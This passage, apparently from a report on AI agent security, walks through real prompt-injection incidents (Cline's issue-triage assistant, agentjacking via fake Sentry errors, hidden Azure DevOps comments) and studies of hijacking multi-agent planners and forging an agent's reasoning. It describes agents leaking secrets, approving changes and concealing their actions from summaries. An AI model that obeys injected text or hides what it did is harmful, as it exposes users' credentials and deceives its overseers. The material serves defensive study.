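Extending the list to larger groups quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. In Spera's model, removing a capability can't make a safe set unsafe, so if the closure of everything the agent has is safe, no smaller group needs checking. Computing the closure is quick, but the company has to repeat it whenever it adds a tool or changes what one can do.

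To decide which capabilities to remove from an unsafe set, Spera looks for minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any one member. The paper classes recognising such a set as coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, because one can check a set quickly by computing its closure, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. Listing all the minimal sets can still take a very long time, because there may be a huge number of them.

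The harder problem is knowing the rules. A closure check would approve the command tool and the file-writing tool unless someone already knew that a script can get a forbidden operation past the filter. SCAN-MCP searches for such links automatically, but it examines two tools at a time and joins the links into a single chain. It may therefore miss a flaw in which a third tool needs something from each of two independent tools.

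## Untrusted text and build tools: poisoned software packages

SCAN-MCP looks for links between the tools on one server. In early 2026, an attacker compromised Cline, an open-source coding agent, through a separate assistant running on Claude that sorted bug reports for Cline's developers. Two of the most important links in the attack were outside that assistant's tools, in the system that built and published Cline.

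### An assistant that read every bug report

Many software projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows, for example to test a change or publish a new version. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that Claude could examine the report and respond. The security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude could run commands, read and write files, and search and fetch web pages. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and no person approved Claude's actions.

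The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude therefore received a stranger's words as part of the developers' request, not as a tool result, so any training it had to distrust tool results probably helped very little.

The developers had also limited the workflow in ways that seemed to leave an attacker little to gain by taking it over. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow could read the project's code but not change it. Khan notes that the only secret directly within reach was the key used to pay for Claude.

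### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

The limits failed because of the project's build cache, a store of downloaded software libraries that saves workflows from fetching them again each time. On GitHub, all workflows on a project's main branch share a cache. Each can read from it and write to it, including workflows that have no use for it. Khan describes how an attacker could exploit this:

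1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title looks like an error message and asks the assistant to install a helper tool before it continues.
2. Claude installs the package. An npm package can contain a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code runs on the temporary machine that GitHub provides for the workflow. Claude has no chance to inspect the script first.
3. The code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the legitimate entries, then stores altered ones under the same names.
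4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a second workflow builds the nightly release, a daily test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, and the attacker's code runs again.
5. The nightly workflow holds the credentials for publishing Cline on npm and on two marketplaces for code editor extensions. The code sends them to the attacker.

GitHub had unintentionally made step 3 easier a month before Cline introduced its assistant. A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and GitHub used to delete old entries only once a day. In November 2025 it began deleting them as soon as a project exceeded its storage limit, which let an attacker replace them within minutes.

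Cline's full releases didn't use the cache, but anyone with the credentials to publish nightly releases could also publish full ones. The extension marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of release.

### What the researcher demonstrated

Khan tested only the first two steps, in his own copy of the project, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. He didn't touch Cline's cache or credentials, so his account of the remaining steps was a prediction. It was well founded, because he had used the cache technique in earlier reports on other projects.

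The model in these tests was Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely fell for Gray Swan's strong injections at the first attempt. Khan's simple request probably did so much better because of where it appeared and how it looked. It was part of the prompt, installing a tool is a normal way to begin a technical job, and the package's address appeared to belong to Cline's own project. (GitHub lets people refer to code in someone else's copy of a project as if it were in the original.)

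Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks, but nobody dealt with the report. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

### What the attacker did

Someone had already used the flaw by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own had opened the issue on January 28, then closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The original title closely followed the ones Khan had used in his tests, and Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public. The attacker therefore probably got the idea from that copy, and can't have got it from Khan's article.

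Between January 31 and February 3, Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly workflow. They matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had written and released. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for Cline on npm and on OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

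Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The company had checked its work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program.

Nobody has published a log of the token leaving Cline's systems, and Bargury couldn't recover the script that the attacker ran. Khan considered the issue-sorting assistant the most obvious way in but wrote that he couldn't be sure. Still, the copied title, the nightly failures a few days later and the working token make it very likely that the attacker used this route.

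The attacker's identity and motive are less certain. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. The same account had tried a different attack on a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, and the software the attacker finally installed was harmless. But a criminal might also practise on a test project, and a bounty hunter has no good reason to publish an unauthorised release to thousands of strangers.

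### What people installed

Cline compared the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, with the previous version and found that only one file differed. That file contained a new version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Rong and colleagues used for their tests.

The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30 a.m., so the bad release was the current version for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at roughly 4,000. It is unknown how many people installed it, because automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and one person may install the same version on several machines. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to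 The Hacker News (2026).

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, describes OpenClaw as a permanent foothold because it runs a background service with wide access to the computer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low because the installation did not set up or start that service. Plate's reading better fits the published script, which only installed the package. Cline also reported that no user data was stolen. However, the attacker could have put anything in that script, and it would have run with the same 4,000 downloads.

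StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's earlier versions had come from an automated system that certifies which code and workflow produced a package, but a user account had published version 2.3.0 by hand, without a certificate. This was possible because the older type of token still worked alongside the safer system. Cline has since eliminated long-lived npm tokens and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

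### The four capabilities that had to meet

This attack required a combination of weaknesses. The table shows what each capability contributed and how far an attacker could have got without it.

| Capability | Where Cline had it | What an attacker could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public text | The issue title went into the assistant's prompt | Nothing through the issue form |
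| Running or installing code | The assistant's command tool | Mislead the assistant about an issue, or misuse its other tools |
| Writing to a shared build cache | Every workflow on the main branch, by GitHub's design | Control a temporary machine and steal the key for Claude |
| A release process that trusts the cache | The nightly workflow, which also held the publishing credentials | Corrupt the cache without reaching the credentials |

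In Spera's terms, the forbidden outcome requires four conditions at once. A reviewer could have found one, the command tool, in the assistant's list of tools and another, the public text, in its prompt. To find the other two, the reviewer would have had to know how GitHub shares caches and how Cline built its nightly release, which most people wouldn't think of as part of an agent's permissions.

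Khan recommended separating the capabilities by giving the assistant no tools for running commands or changing files, making the release workflows ignore the cache, and giving the nightly version its own package name and credentials. Removing the command tool is the simplest change, since an assistant can sort bug reports without one. Cline now compares the original arrangement to giving "every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on its build machines.

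### How common such workflows are

Cline's developers had built their workflow on the Claude Code GitHub Action, a ready-made component from Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) later found that this component could expose a workflow's secrets when Claude read untrusted issues or comments. The component could hide the secrets from commands that Claude ran, but Claude could still access them through its file-reading tool, which lacked this protection.

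Removing the command tool doesn't always make a workflow safe. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines a template from GitHub's official collection in which a model summarises each new issue. The model doesn't need to run commands, but the workflow inserts the summary into a command that posts it as a comment. An attacker who controls the summary's wording can therefore make the workflow run commands of their choice. This is much like SQL injection, except that the malicious text comes from the model.

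The same study found a milder flaw in an example workflow from Google. The workflow checked the labels in the model's output but not which issue they were for, so a malicious issue could alter the labels on other people's issues and proposed changes. Google updated the workflow after the researchers reported the flaw.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on five live workflows from four AI providers. The most serious flaws came from configuration files. An attacker can include such a file in a proposed change to a project, and the agent reviewing the change loads the file as instructions from the project's owners before anyone has accepted the change. This can expose credentials or lead the agent to approve a bad change. Two of these attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub. The planted AGENTS.md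 files described earlier depend on the same trust in configuration files, but here the attacker doesn't have to get a file onto anyone's computer.

### Agentjacking: a fake error report

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, described an attack it calls "agentjacking". The attack starts with an error report and ends with the attacker's package running on a developer's computer.

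Agentjacking uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps and websites. A website that reports its errors to Sentry has a key in its public code, which lets anyone submit a report but not read any. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attack works from there. The attacker uses the key to send a fake error, formatted so that part of it looks like Sentry's advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and follows the advice. The attacker's code then runs with the developer's permissions.

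Like the Supabase ticket, the fake report enters through a channel that has to accept text from outsiders. It also offers a fix to a developer who has asked for errors to be fixed, which may be why the attack worked so often. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, including runs in which the researchers had told the agents to ignore untrusted data.

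Tenet Security's demonstration of agentjacking extended beyond the laboratory. Its report, *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), describes both "controlled testing" and confirmed runs at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Neither account describes a criminal using the technique. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with public keys that an attacker could use to send them fake error reports, though many of these organisations may never let an agent read their error reports.

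Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. An attacker can presumably avoid the filter by rewording the report. Sentry has a point, because any visitor's browser can send it error reports and it can't easily tell real ones from invented ones. It could still make outsiders' text look different from its own advice so that attackers can't pass one off as the other, though this might not remove the risk.

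The demonstration went no further than the developer's machine and didn't poison any published software. But that machine may hold credentials for the company's code and build systems, which an attacker could steal and use to poison the software it publishes, as in the Cline case.

### The Azure DevOps case: a hidden comment

A month later, Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on agents that review code in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and running builds. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, describes it in detail.

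Someone who proposes a code change can hide a comment in its description. The comment is invisible on the web page, but Microsoft's MCP server passes it to the agent in full. Manifold used a hidden comment to tell the agent to approve the change, start a production release in another project, open a page of secrets in that project's internal wiki and post the contents where the attacker could read them. It also told the agent to leave all of this out of its summary. The agent complied, using the permissions of the developer who had asked for the review. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and with Claude Code.

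The attacker directly gains a stolen wiki page, much as in the thefts described earlier. The approval and the release matter more for software safety because reviewing a change and deciding when to publish are two of the main points at which a company can stop malicious code, and one injected comment controlled both. Manifold didn't combine them into a poisoned product, and the release it started was in a different project from the proposed change.

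Microsoft had already built a defence that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Microsoft applied this defence to build output and wiki pages but not to descriptions of proposed changes, which outsiders are more likely to write. Microsoft acknowledged Manifold's report and began to assess it, but had released no fix by July 22, the day after Manifold published its findings.

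### When the poisoned package is itself a tool

In the Cline case, an attacker misled an agent and so gained the means to publish a bad package. A bad package can also harm the agents that use it. The best-known example is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service for apps. The package copied Postmark's real MCP server, but Postmark was not involved.

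The package worked properly for 15 versions. In September 2025, its maker added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi discovered the change when the package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week. The maker then removed it from npm, but that did not remove the copies people had already installed.

This attack involved no prompt injection. When the model used postmark-mcp to email a customer, the tool itself added the second recipient. The malicious weather server in *Trivial Trojans*, by contrast, had to get the model to leak the data. Even a model that resisted every injection would therefore have leaked just as much through postmark-mcp, and a user who checked each tool call would have seen nothing wrong. A company looking for dangerous combinations of tools would also have missed the attack, because it took only one tool.

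The two directions call for different precautions. A company can protect itself from packages like postmark-mcp by checking who publishes a tool and reviewing updates before installing them, as with any other software. These checks would not have protected Cline's developers, whose assistant used an official component from Anthropic. Checking the publisher's name would not have protected Cline's users either, because the bad version came from Cline's real account.

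### How one agent's mistake reaches many users

A theft of the kind described earlier requires each victim's agent to read the hostile text and obey it. The Cline attack required this of only one agent, because ordinary installation software carried out the rest of the attack on every machine that downloaded the new version.

The victims therefore don't have to be agent users. Cline's customers are, but the added script ran during installation, before anyone had started Cline. If an attacker did the same to a project that makes a calendar library, the script would run on the computers of developers who have never used an AI agent, and malicious code in the library itself could reach the people who use those developers' apps. Neither group could protect itself by choosing a better model or limiting an agent's tools.

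This means that an attack with a low success rate can still reach every user. In the earlier example, a hostile page fooled 0.2% of 10,000 agents, and 20 users lost their files. Suppose instead that a project with 10,000 users has one assistant that follows hostile instructions 0.2% of the time. One attempt then has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching all 10,000 users, which still averages 20 victims. The attacker can also try again, and 500 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Opening 500 strange issues on one project would attract attention, but an attacker could spread them over many projects that use similar assistants.

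The nightly workflow that held Cline's npm token also held the credentials for its editor extension. The company had recently celebrated five million installs, and editors can install new versions of an extension automatically. If the attacker obtained all the credentials in late January, they had more than a week to publish a malicious extension before Cline replaced the marketplace credentials on February 9. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

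Developers are also valuable targets because many publish their own software. In the Shai-Hulud attacks of 2025, malicious npm packages stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained. A coding tool like Cline would be a good starting point for such an attack.

Users have some protection that doesn't depend on the project's developers. Likhith recommends that companies wait before accepting a new version of any package, and StepSecurity's product sets the wait to two days by default. That would have been enough here, since the bad version was current for only eight hours, but the wait also delays security fixes. Anyone who installed version 2.3.0 has to remove OpenClaw separately, because updating Cline leaves it on the computer.

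## Web fetch and a coordinating planner: false reports that redirect the work

Cline's assistant could both read a stranger's text and run commands. Some developers divide these jobs among several agents, so that one reads web pages, another runs code, and a planner, often called an orchestrator, directs them. The agent that reads hostile text then has few tools to misuse. But the planner uses that agent's reports to decide what happens next, so an attacker who can influence the reports may still be able to use the other agents.

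### Two ways a planner can amplify an injection

A planner can make an injection succeed more often, because text that a single agent would reject may get through when several agents handle it. It can also let a hostile page trigger tools that the agent reading the page doesn't have.

These effects are independent. An agent that can only read web pages can't run an attacker's code, however easy it is to fool. If a planner connects it to an agent that can, the injection has a wider reach, even if it succeeds no more often than before. The success rate can rise even when a planner adds no new tools.

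Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK*. They say that interaction between agents can change both likelihood and privilege, among other things, but warn that an attack's success against a team doesn't show that interaction mattered. Researchers have to run a comparison without the interaction. If the attack works equally well without it, the agents already had the weakness. Yang, Xu and colleagues also note that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

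### A false error report, step by step

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, described an attack they call control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which the parts of a program act, which in a team of agents is largely up to the planner. The attack needs only a web page or a file that one of the agents will read:

1. The user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of a page. The planner gives the job to the web-reading agent.
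2. The page contains a fake error report. According to the report, the content is unavailable until someone runs a certain piece of code.
3. The web-reading agent tells the planner that it ran into an error and passes on the suggested remedy.
4. The planner takes this as a status update. One step has failed and there is a known fix, so it asks the code-running agent to apply the fix.
5. The code-running agent runs the attacker's code on the user's computer.

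The web-reading agent did its job in step 3, because the page did contain an error report. It didn't have to call a forbidden tool. The code-running agent received its request from the planner, as usual. Only the planner made a poor decision, based on a report from its own team.

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) independently reproduces the attack on another framework for building agents, Google's Agent Development Kit. The demonstration has the same three roles, but its web-reading agent hands the work directly to the code-running agent. The security company published no success rates.

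### Data and coordination metadata

Agents in a team exchange data and coordination metadata. Data is the material the user asked about, such as the text of an article or a list of prices. Coordination metadata is information about whether a step succeeded, what went wrong and which agent should act next. A planner should treat a web page's contents as data, but it has to act on coordination metadata, or it couldn't respond when something fails.

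An ordinary program usually receives reports about its task separately from the content it fetches. For example, a web server reports a missing page with a numeric code, so the program doesn't have to look for that code in the text of an article. In the systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked, reports and content arrive as text in the same message. A page can therefore contain a sentence that looks like a report about the task, and the planner can't reliably tell that the page's author wrote it.

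This makes the attack harder to recognise than an open command. Developers can train a model to distrust a page that orders it to send someone a password, but working agents see error messages with suggested fixes all day and should usually follow the suggestions.

The web-reading agent can make matters worse by rewording what it read. Yang and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the origin of a statement even when each exchange between agents is valid. If the agent reports "the page says that it needs this code to load", the planner can at least see that the claim came from the page. If the agent shortens this to "the page needs this code to load", the attacker's claim looks like the agent's own finding.

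### Why a refusal didn't always stop the task

When a single agent refuses to run suspicious code, the attack normally ends there. In a team of agents, the refusal goes back to the planner, which may treat it as another failed step. A good planner tries to work around failed steps, so it may rephrase the request, leave out the part that caused concern, or give the job to a different agent.

Triedman and colleagues found that hijacking could succeed even when individual agents refused to carry out harmful actions. Trail of Bits notes that it works even when an agent has explicitly recognised the text as unsafe. The warning appears in the conversation, but nothing requires the planner to stop. A developer could add a fixed rule that ends the task or brings in the user whenever an agent reports a security concern. This would also interrupt some legitimate work, since agents sometimes refuse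 harmless requests.

The code-running agent may be the least likely to refuse. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, even without prompt injection. It attributes this to models applying looser rules to requests from other agents than to requests from people. So developers can't count on the last agent in the chain to catch what the others missed.

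### Where the attack worked

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building teams of agents, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with several models and ways of coordinating the agents. They found that malicious web pages and files could make these systems run an attacker's code on the user's device or leak sensitive data.

The attack succeeded even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection, so the models weren't simply following every instruction they read. Testing each agent only with ordinary injections would have made these systems look safer than they were. But the result doesn't show how much the planner contributed, because a single agent with the same tools might also be misled by a false report.

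The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the attack works on current products.

### Whether the planner itself raises the success rate

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, came closer to isolating the planner's effect. They planted one malicious email in a collection of real company emails and had a user ask ordinary questions about common topics. The email was meant to make the system run a script that stole the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

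With GPT-4o, a single agent ran the script in 2% to 4% of attempts. A team coordinated by Magentic-One, an orchestrator in AutoGen, ran it in 56% to 80%, depending on how the attacker ensured that the system would find the email. The single agent could already run Python code, so access to code execution doesn't explain the difference. The gap was smaller with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, which ran the script in 4% to 26% of attempts alone and 36% to 56% in a team.

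The researchers suggest that the code-running agent trusted a script from a teammate because it saw neither the malicious email nor the user's question. In the single-agent version, the model that decided whether to run the script could also see the email in which a stranger requested it.

The two tests used different emails. The researchers rewrote the injected text for the team, following a template from earlier work on attacking such systems, so some of the increase could be due to the better wording. The sample was also small, with ten questions and five runs of each, so 2% is a single success.

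Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, provide a fairer comparison, although their attack enters through a database instead of a web page. They gave a database agent the same planted text with and without an orchestrator above it. In both cases the text tried to get the agent to copy private records into a table that the attacker could read. The table shows how many user queries it took, on average, for one attack to succeed in a small, a medium and a large database:

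| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, no success | 225, 500, 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success in any | 78, 450, 500 |

The orchestrator made the attack clearly more successful against the two GPT-4.1 models and somewhat less successful against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack succeeded only a handful of times against the other two models, too few to conclude much, though Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data under an orchestrator and never did so alone. Naik and colleagues conclude that a model's safety as a single agent doesn't predict its safety in a team, or vice versa.

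A planner can therefore raise the success rate of an injection, several-fold for some models, but this doesn't hold in general. The large increase that Chang, Bao and colleagues measured is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

### Reaching tools that the reading agent doesn't hold

The evidence for wider reach is more straightforward. In the main version of the *OMNI-LEAK* attack, the database agent can read private records but can't send anything, while a second agent can send emails but can't access the database. Neither has any information about the other, and only the orchestrator can call both.

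The attacker puts text in a field of a public table, for example by filing a complaint as a customer. When an employee with access to private data asks a question that involves this table, the database agent follows the planted text and fetches everyone's social security numbers. It returns them to the orchestrator with a message that they must be sent to a certain email address, and the orchestrator has the email agent send them. Some of the planted texts described sending the numbers as an unfinished step that was blocking the employee's request, which is again a false report about the state of the work.

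The two agents together have the lethal trifecta, although neither has it alone. Dividing tools among agents is a safeguard only if something also restricts what the planner passes between them.

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, and at least one version of this attack worked against four of them. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine queries, while o4-mini leaked them in only one set-up, about once in every 500 queries. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data and often flagged the planted text as suspicious. Even a rate of one in 500 may be too high for a company. If 100 employees each make one query a day that brings up the planted text, the attacker can expect to succeed within about five days.

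The researchers also tested combinations of models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. The weak database agent had paraphrased the malicious instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the strong orchestrator had nothing suspicious to detect. A company using cheaper models to save money should therefore be careful about using them for the agents that read outside text, even though those jobs look simple.

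A related weakness affected ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can discover one another and share work. AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, found that injected text could make an agent use this feature to bring in others for unauthorised actions, even with protections switched on. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) lists copying company data, changing records and gaining higher privileges among the possible results. Aaron Costello of AppOmni said that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and attributed it to default settings.

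The default settings grouped agents into teams automatically, so a customer could have connected a low-risk agent to a powerful one without deciding to. AppOmni advises customers to separate agents by duty and require supervision for powerful actions.

Connections between agents can also run in a circle. In another demonstration by Trail of Bits, the code-running agent can create web pages and the web-reading agent can pass it code. A hostile page gets the code-running agent to publish a second page. When the web-reading agent visits that page, the visit leaves behind a standing preference to run any code the system finds. The next harmless-looking page containing code sets off the attack again. Someone who drew the system as a simple chain from reading to running would miss this route.

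### Results on newer models

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested more recent models with a different attack on agents that browse the web, so its results are not a strict replication. The attack, called the Telephone Loop, leads the agents from one hostile site to a second that holds the main instructions. The paper reports 36 runs per model, 12 in each of three set-ups: a basic one, one with extended reasoning and one with added protections.

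| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0% |

Claude 4.6 never reached the second site, and in 92% of runs it warned about the suspicious instructions on the first. The other three models reached the second site every time. The large improvement over the previous Claude version suggests that training can teach a model to recognise at least some such attacks.

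Turning on reasoning didn't help, and the attack worked in every run against both GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. If the attack depends on a plausible account of what the task requires, a model that thinks longer may just work out more carefully how to comply. The added protections stopped almost all attacks on Claude 4.5 but left the GPT models vulnerable. With only 12 runs for each combination, small differences between the figures mean little.

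The GPT systems also gave no warning when they resisted an attack, and a successful attack showed up as an unexplained crash. A company running such a system might not learn that anyone had attacked it.

Newer models probably resist these attacks better, but Claude 4.6 got its perfect score against only one fixed attack. Rong and colleagues' database attack, which also made a harmful step look necessary to the task, still succeeded in many cases against GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

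### Attacking the planner or the agent that carries out its plan

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined which part of a team of agents is the most damaging to attack. Their systems have a planner, which can read but not change the user's accounts and files, and an executor, which uses the tools. The benchmark has 84 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. They combined each task with attacks meant either to cause harm, for example by setting up payments to the attacker, or to leak private data.

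They inserted the attacker's text at three points in the conversation between the two agents. The GPT system used GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and the Gemini system used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles.

| Where the text went in | GPT, harmful action | Gemini, harmful action | GPT, privacy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's initial input | 82% | 89% | 73% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 61% | 85% | 53% |
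| The executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% | 57% |

Attacks on the planner's input succeeded most often in every case. Dong and colleagues think this is because a planner that accepts a bad goal builds it into every later step, whereas a misled executor usually spoils only one part of the task. The gap ranges from about 3 to 21 percentage points. In a separate test, the attacker changed the standing instructions of either the planner or the executor. For harmful actions by the Gemini system, both attacks succeeded 85% of the time.

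The attacker in this experiment could edit messages inside the system, which the author of a web page can't do. The page's text has to pass through the agent that reads it, which may ignore it, shorten it or add a warning. The 82% and 89% figures therefore don't apply to web injection, where the planner's first input contains nothing the attacker wrote.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a false report from a web page, because the executor's message to the planner includes its tool results. Attacks on that message worked in 57% to 78% of cases. The rate for a web page is probably lower still, because the researchers added the text to the finished message, so no agent had a chance to filter it.

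In *PEAR*, the same GPT system also complied 85% of the time when the user asked outright for the harmful actions, slightly more often than when the researchers injected the requests into the planner's input. The benchmark therefore measures, in large part, how willing these models are to perform the actions at all. Its results support the view that the planner's input deserves the most protection, but they provide less evidence about how easily an outsider could reach that input.

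### Defences against a hijacked planner

One defence is to have another model check whether each step serves the user's request. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jha, Triedman and colleagues found that hijacking could get past such checks, including those in Meta's LlamaFirewall, even when an advanced model did the checking. A false error report makes running the code look like part of the task, so a model checking whether the step is relevant will tend to approve it. The checker may also see too little of the conversation to know where the suggestion to run the code came from.

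The paper proposes a defence called ControlValve, adapted from a method that protects ordinary programs. It maps which agents may call which others, sets rules for each call, and blocks any call that departs from the map or the rules. For a request to summarise a page, the map would have no route to the code-running agent, so ControlValve would block any call to that agent prompted by a false report. The protection is weaker when the user's task requires running code, because the map then includes that route and only the rules can prevent its misuse. A related approach, which fixes the whole plan before any agent reads outside text, has the same difficulty with tasks whose later steps depend on what the agents find.

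Trail of Bits also recommends using ordinary software instead of a model to check the sequence of calls, and attaching a record of origin to each piece of text as it passes between agents. Checking a single agent isn't enough, as one of its demonstrations shows. The web-reading agent screens the pages it fetches, but the attacker puts the instruction in the web address, which the screening doesn't cover.

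Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured four defences on a team of six agents that analyse financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each:

| Defence | Injection through tool results | Injection through messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
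| Screening of text at every agent | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Including attacks typed in by the user, the paper puts overall success at 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after them. (The figures by category work out nearer 3%.)

Signed messages did nothing against injection through tool results, which is how a false error report gets in. A signature proves that the web-reading agent sent the report, and in Triedman and colleagues' attack that agent did send it. Restricting tools by role has a similar limit, because the code-running agent in that attack used a tool it was supposed to have. The monitoring looks more promising, since a request for a summary does not usually involve the code-running agent.

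Paul and Nandy tested three old models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and report the worst result among them. Newer models would probably start from a lower rate. But they measured the defences against a fixed set of 50 texts for each attack, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences could do better. They cite a review in which adaptive attacks on leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

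## Web fetch and a reasoning model: outside text taken for the agent's own plan

A planner that directs other agents has to trust their reports, whereas an agent working alone relies heavily on text it has just written. An attacker can exploit this reliance with a web page that imitates the agent's own text.

### How reasoning leads to the next tool call

Most current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. If the reasoning leads to the conclusion that the agent needs a certain file, the most likely next step is a call that opens it. The reasoning therefore works as a short plan, even in an agent without a planning tool.

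A model's reasoning has its own role in the context, as the user's messages do. The model should act on its own conclusions, because reasoning would be of little use if the model doubted all of it. Text that the model mistakes for its own reasoning can therefore influence it more than a command that openly comes from a stranger.

The timing also helps an attacker. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that in a ReAct loop, untrusted text arrives just before the model chooses its next action.

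### A page that imitates the agent's reasoning

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this with an agent that could run commands and had a file of secrets in its workspace. The user asked for a short summary of a Wikipedia page and, in the published transcript, also warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

The researchers made two versions of each of 100 pages. One contained a hidden command, worded like a user's request, to upload the secrets to an outside website. The other contained the same kind of command followed by a paragraph of fake reasoning, which noted that such uploads are usually forbidden, then cited an invented rule allowing this one.

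The plain command worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. With the fake reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. In the published transcript, the agent noted that it shouldn't upload secrets, then did so anyway. An attempt counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file, whether or not the upload went through.

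The study's main models all came from OpenAI: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers also tried forged reasoning on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, where it succeeded in 74% to 92% of attempts.

### The style matters more than the argument

In a chat setting, fake reasoning worked almost as well with absurd excuses as with plausible ones, so its success doesn't seem to depend much on giving the model a good excuse. Ye and colleagues put fake reasoning into 313 harmful requests, which succeeded 63% of the time with plausible excuses and 60% with absurd ones, such as a rule that allowed the request because the user was wearing a green shirt.

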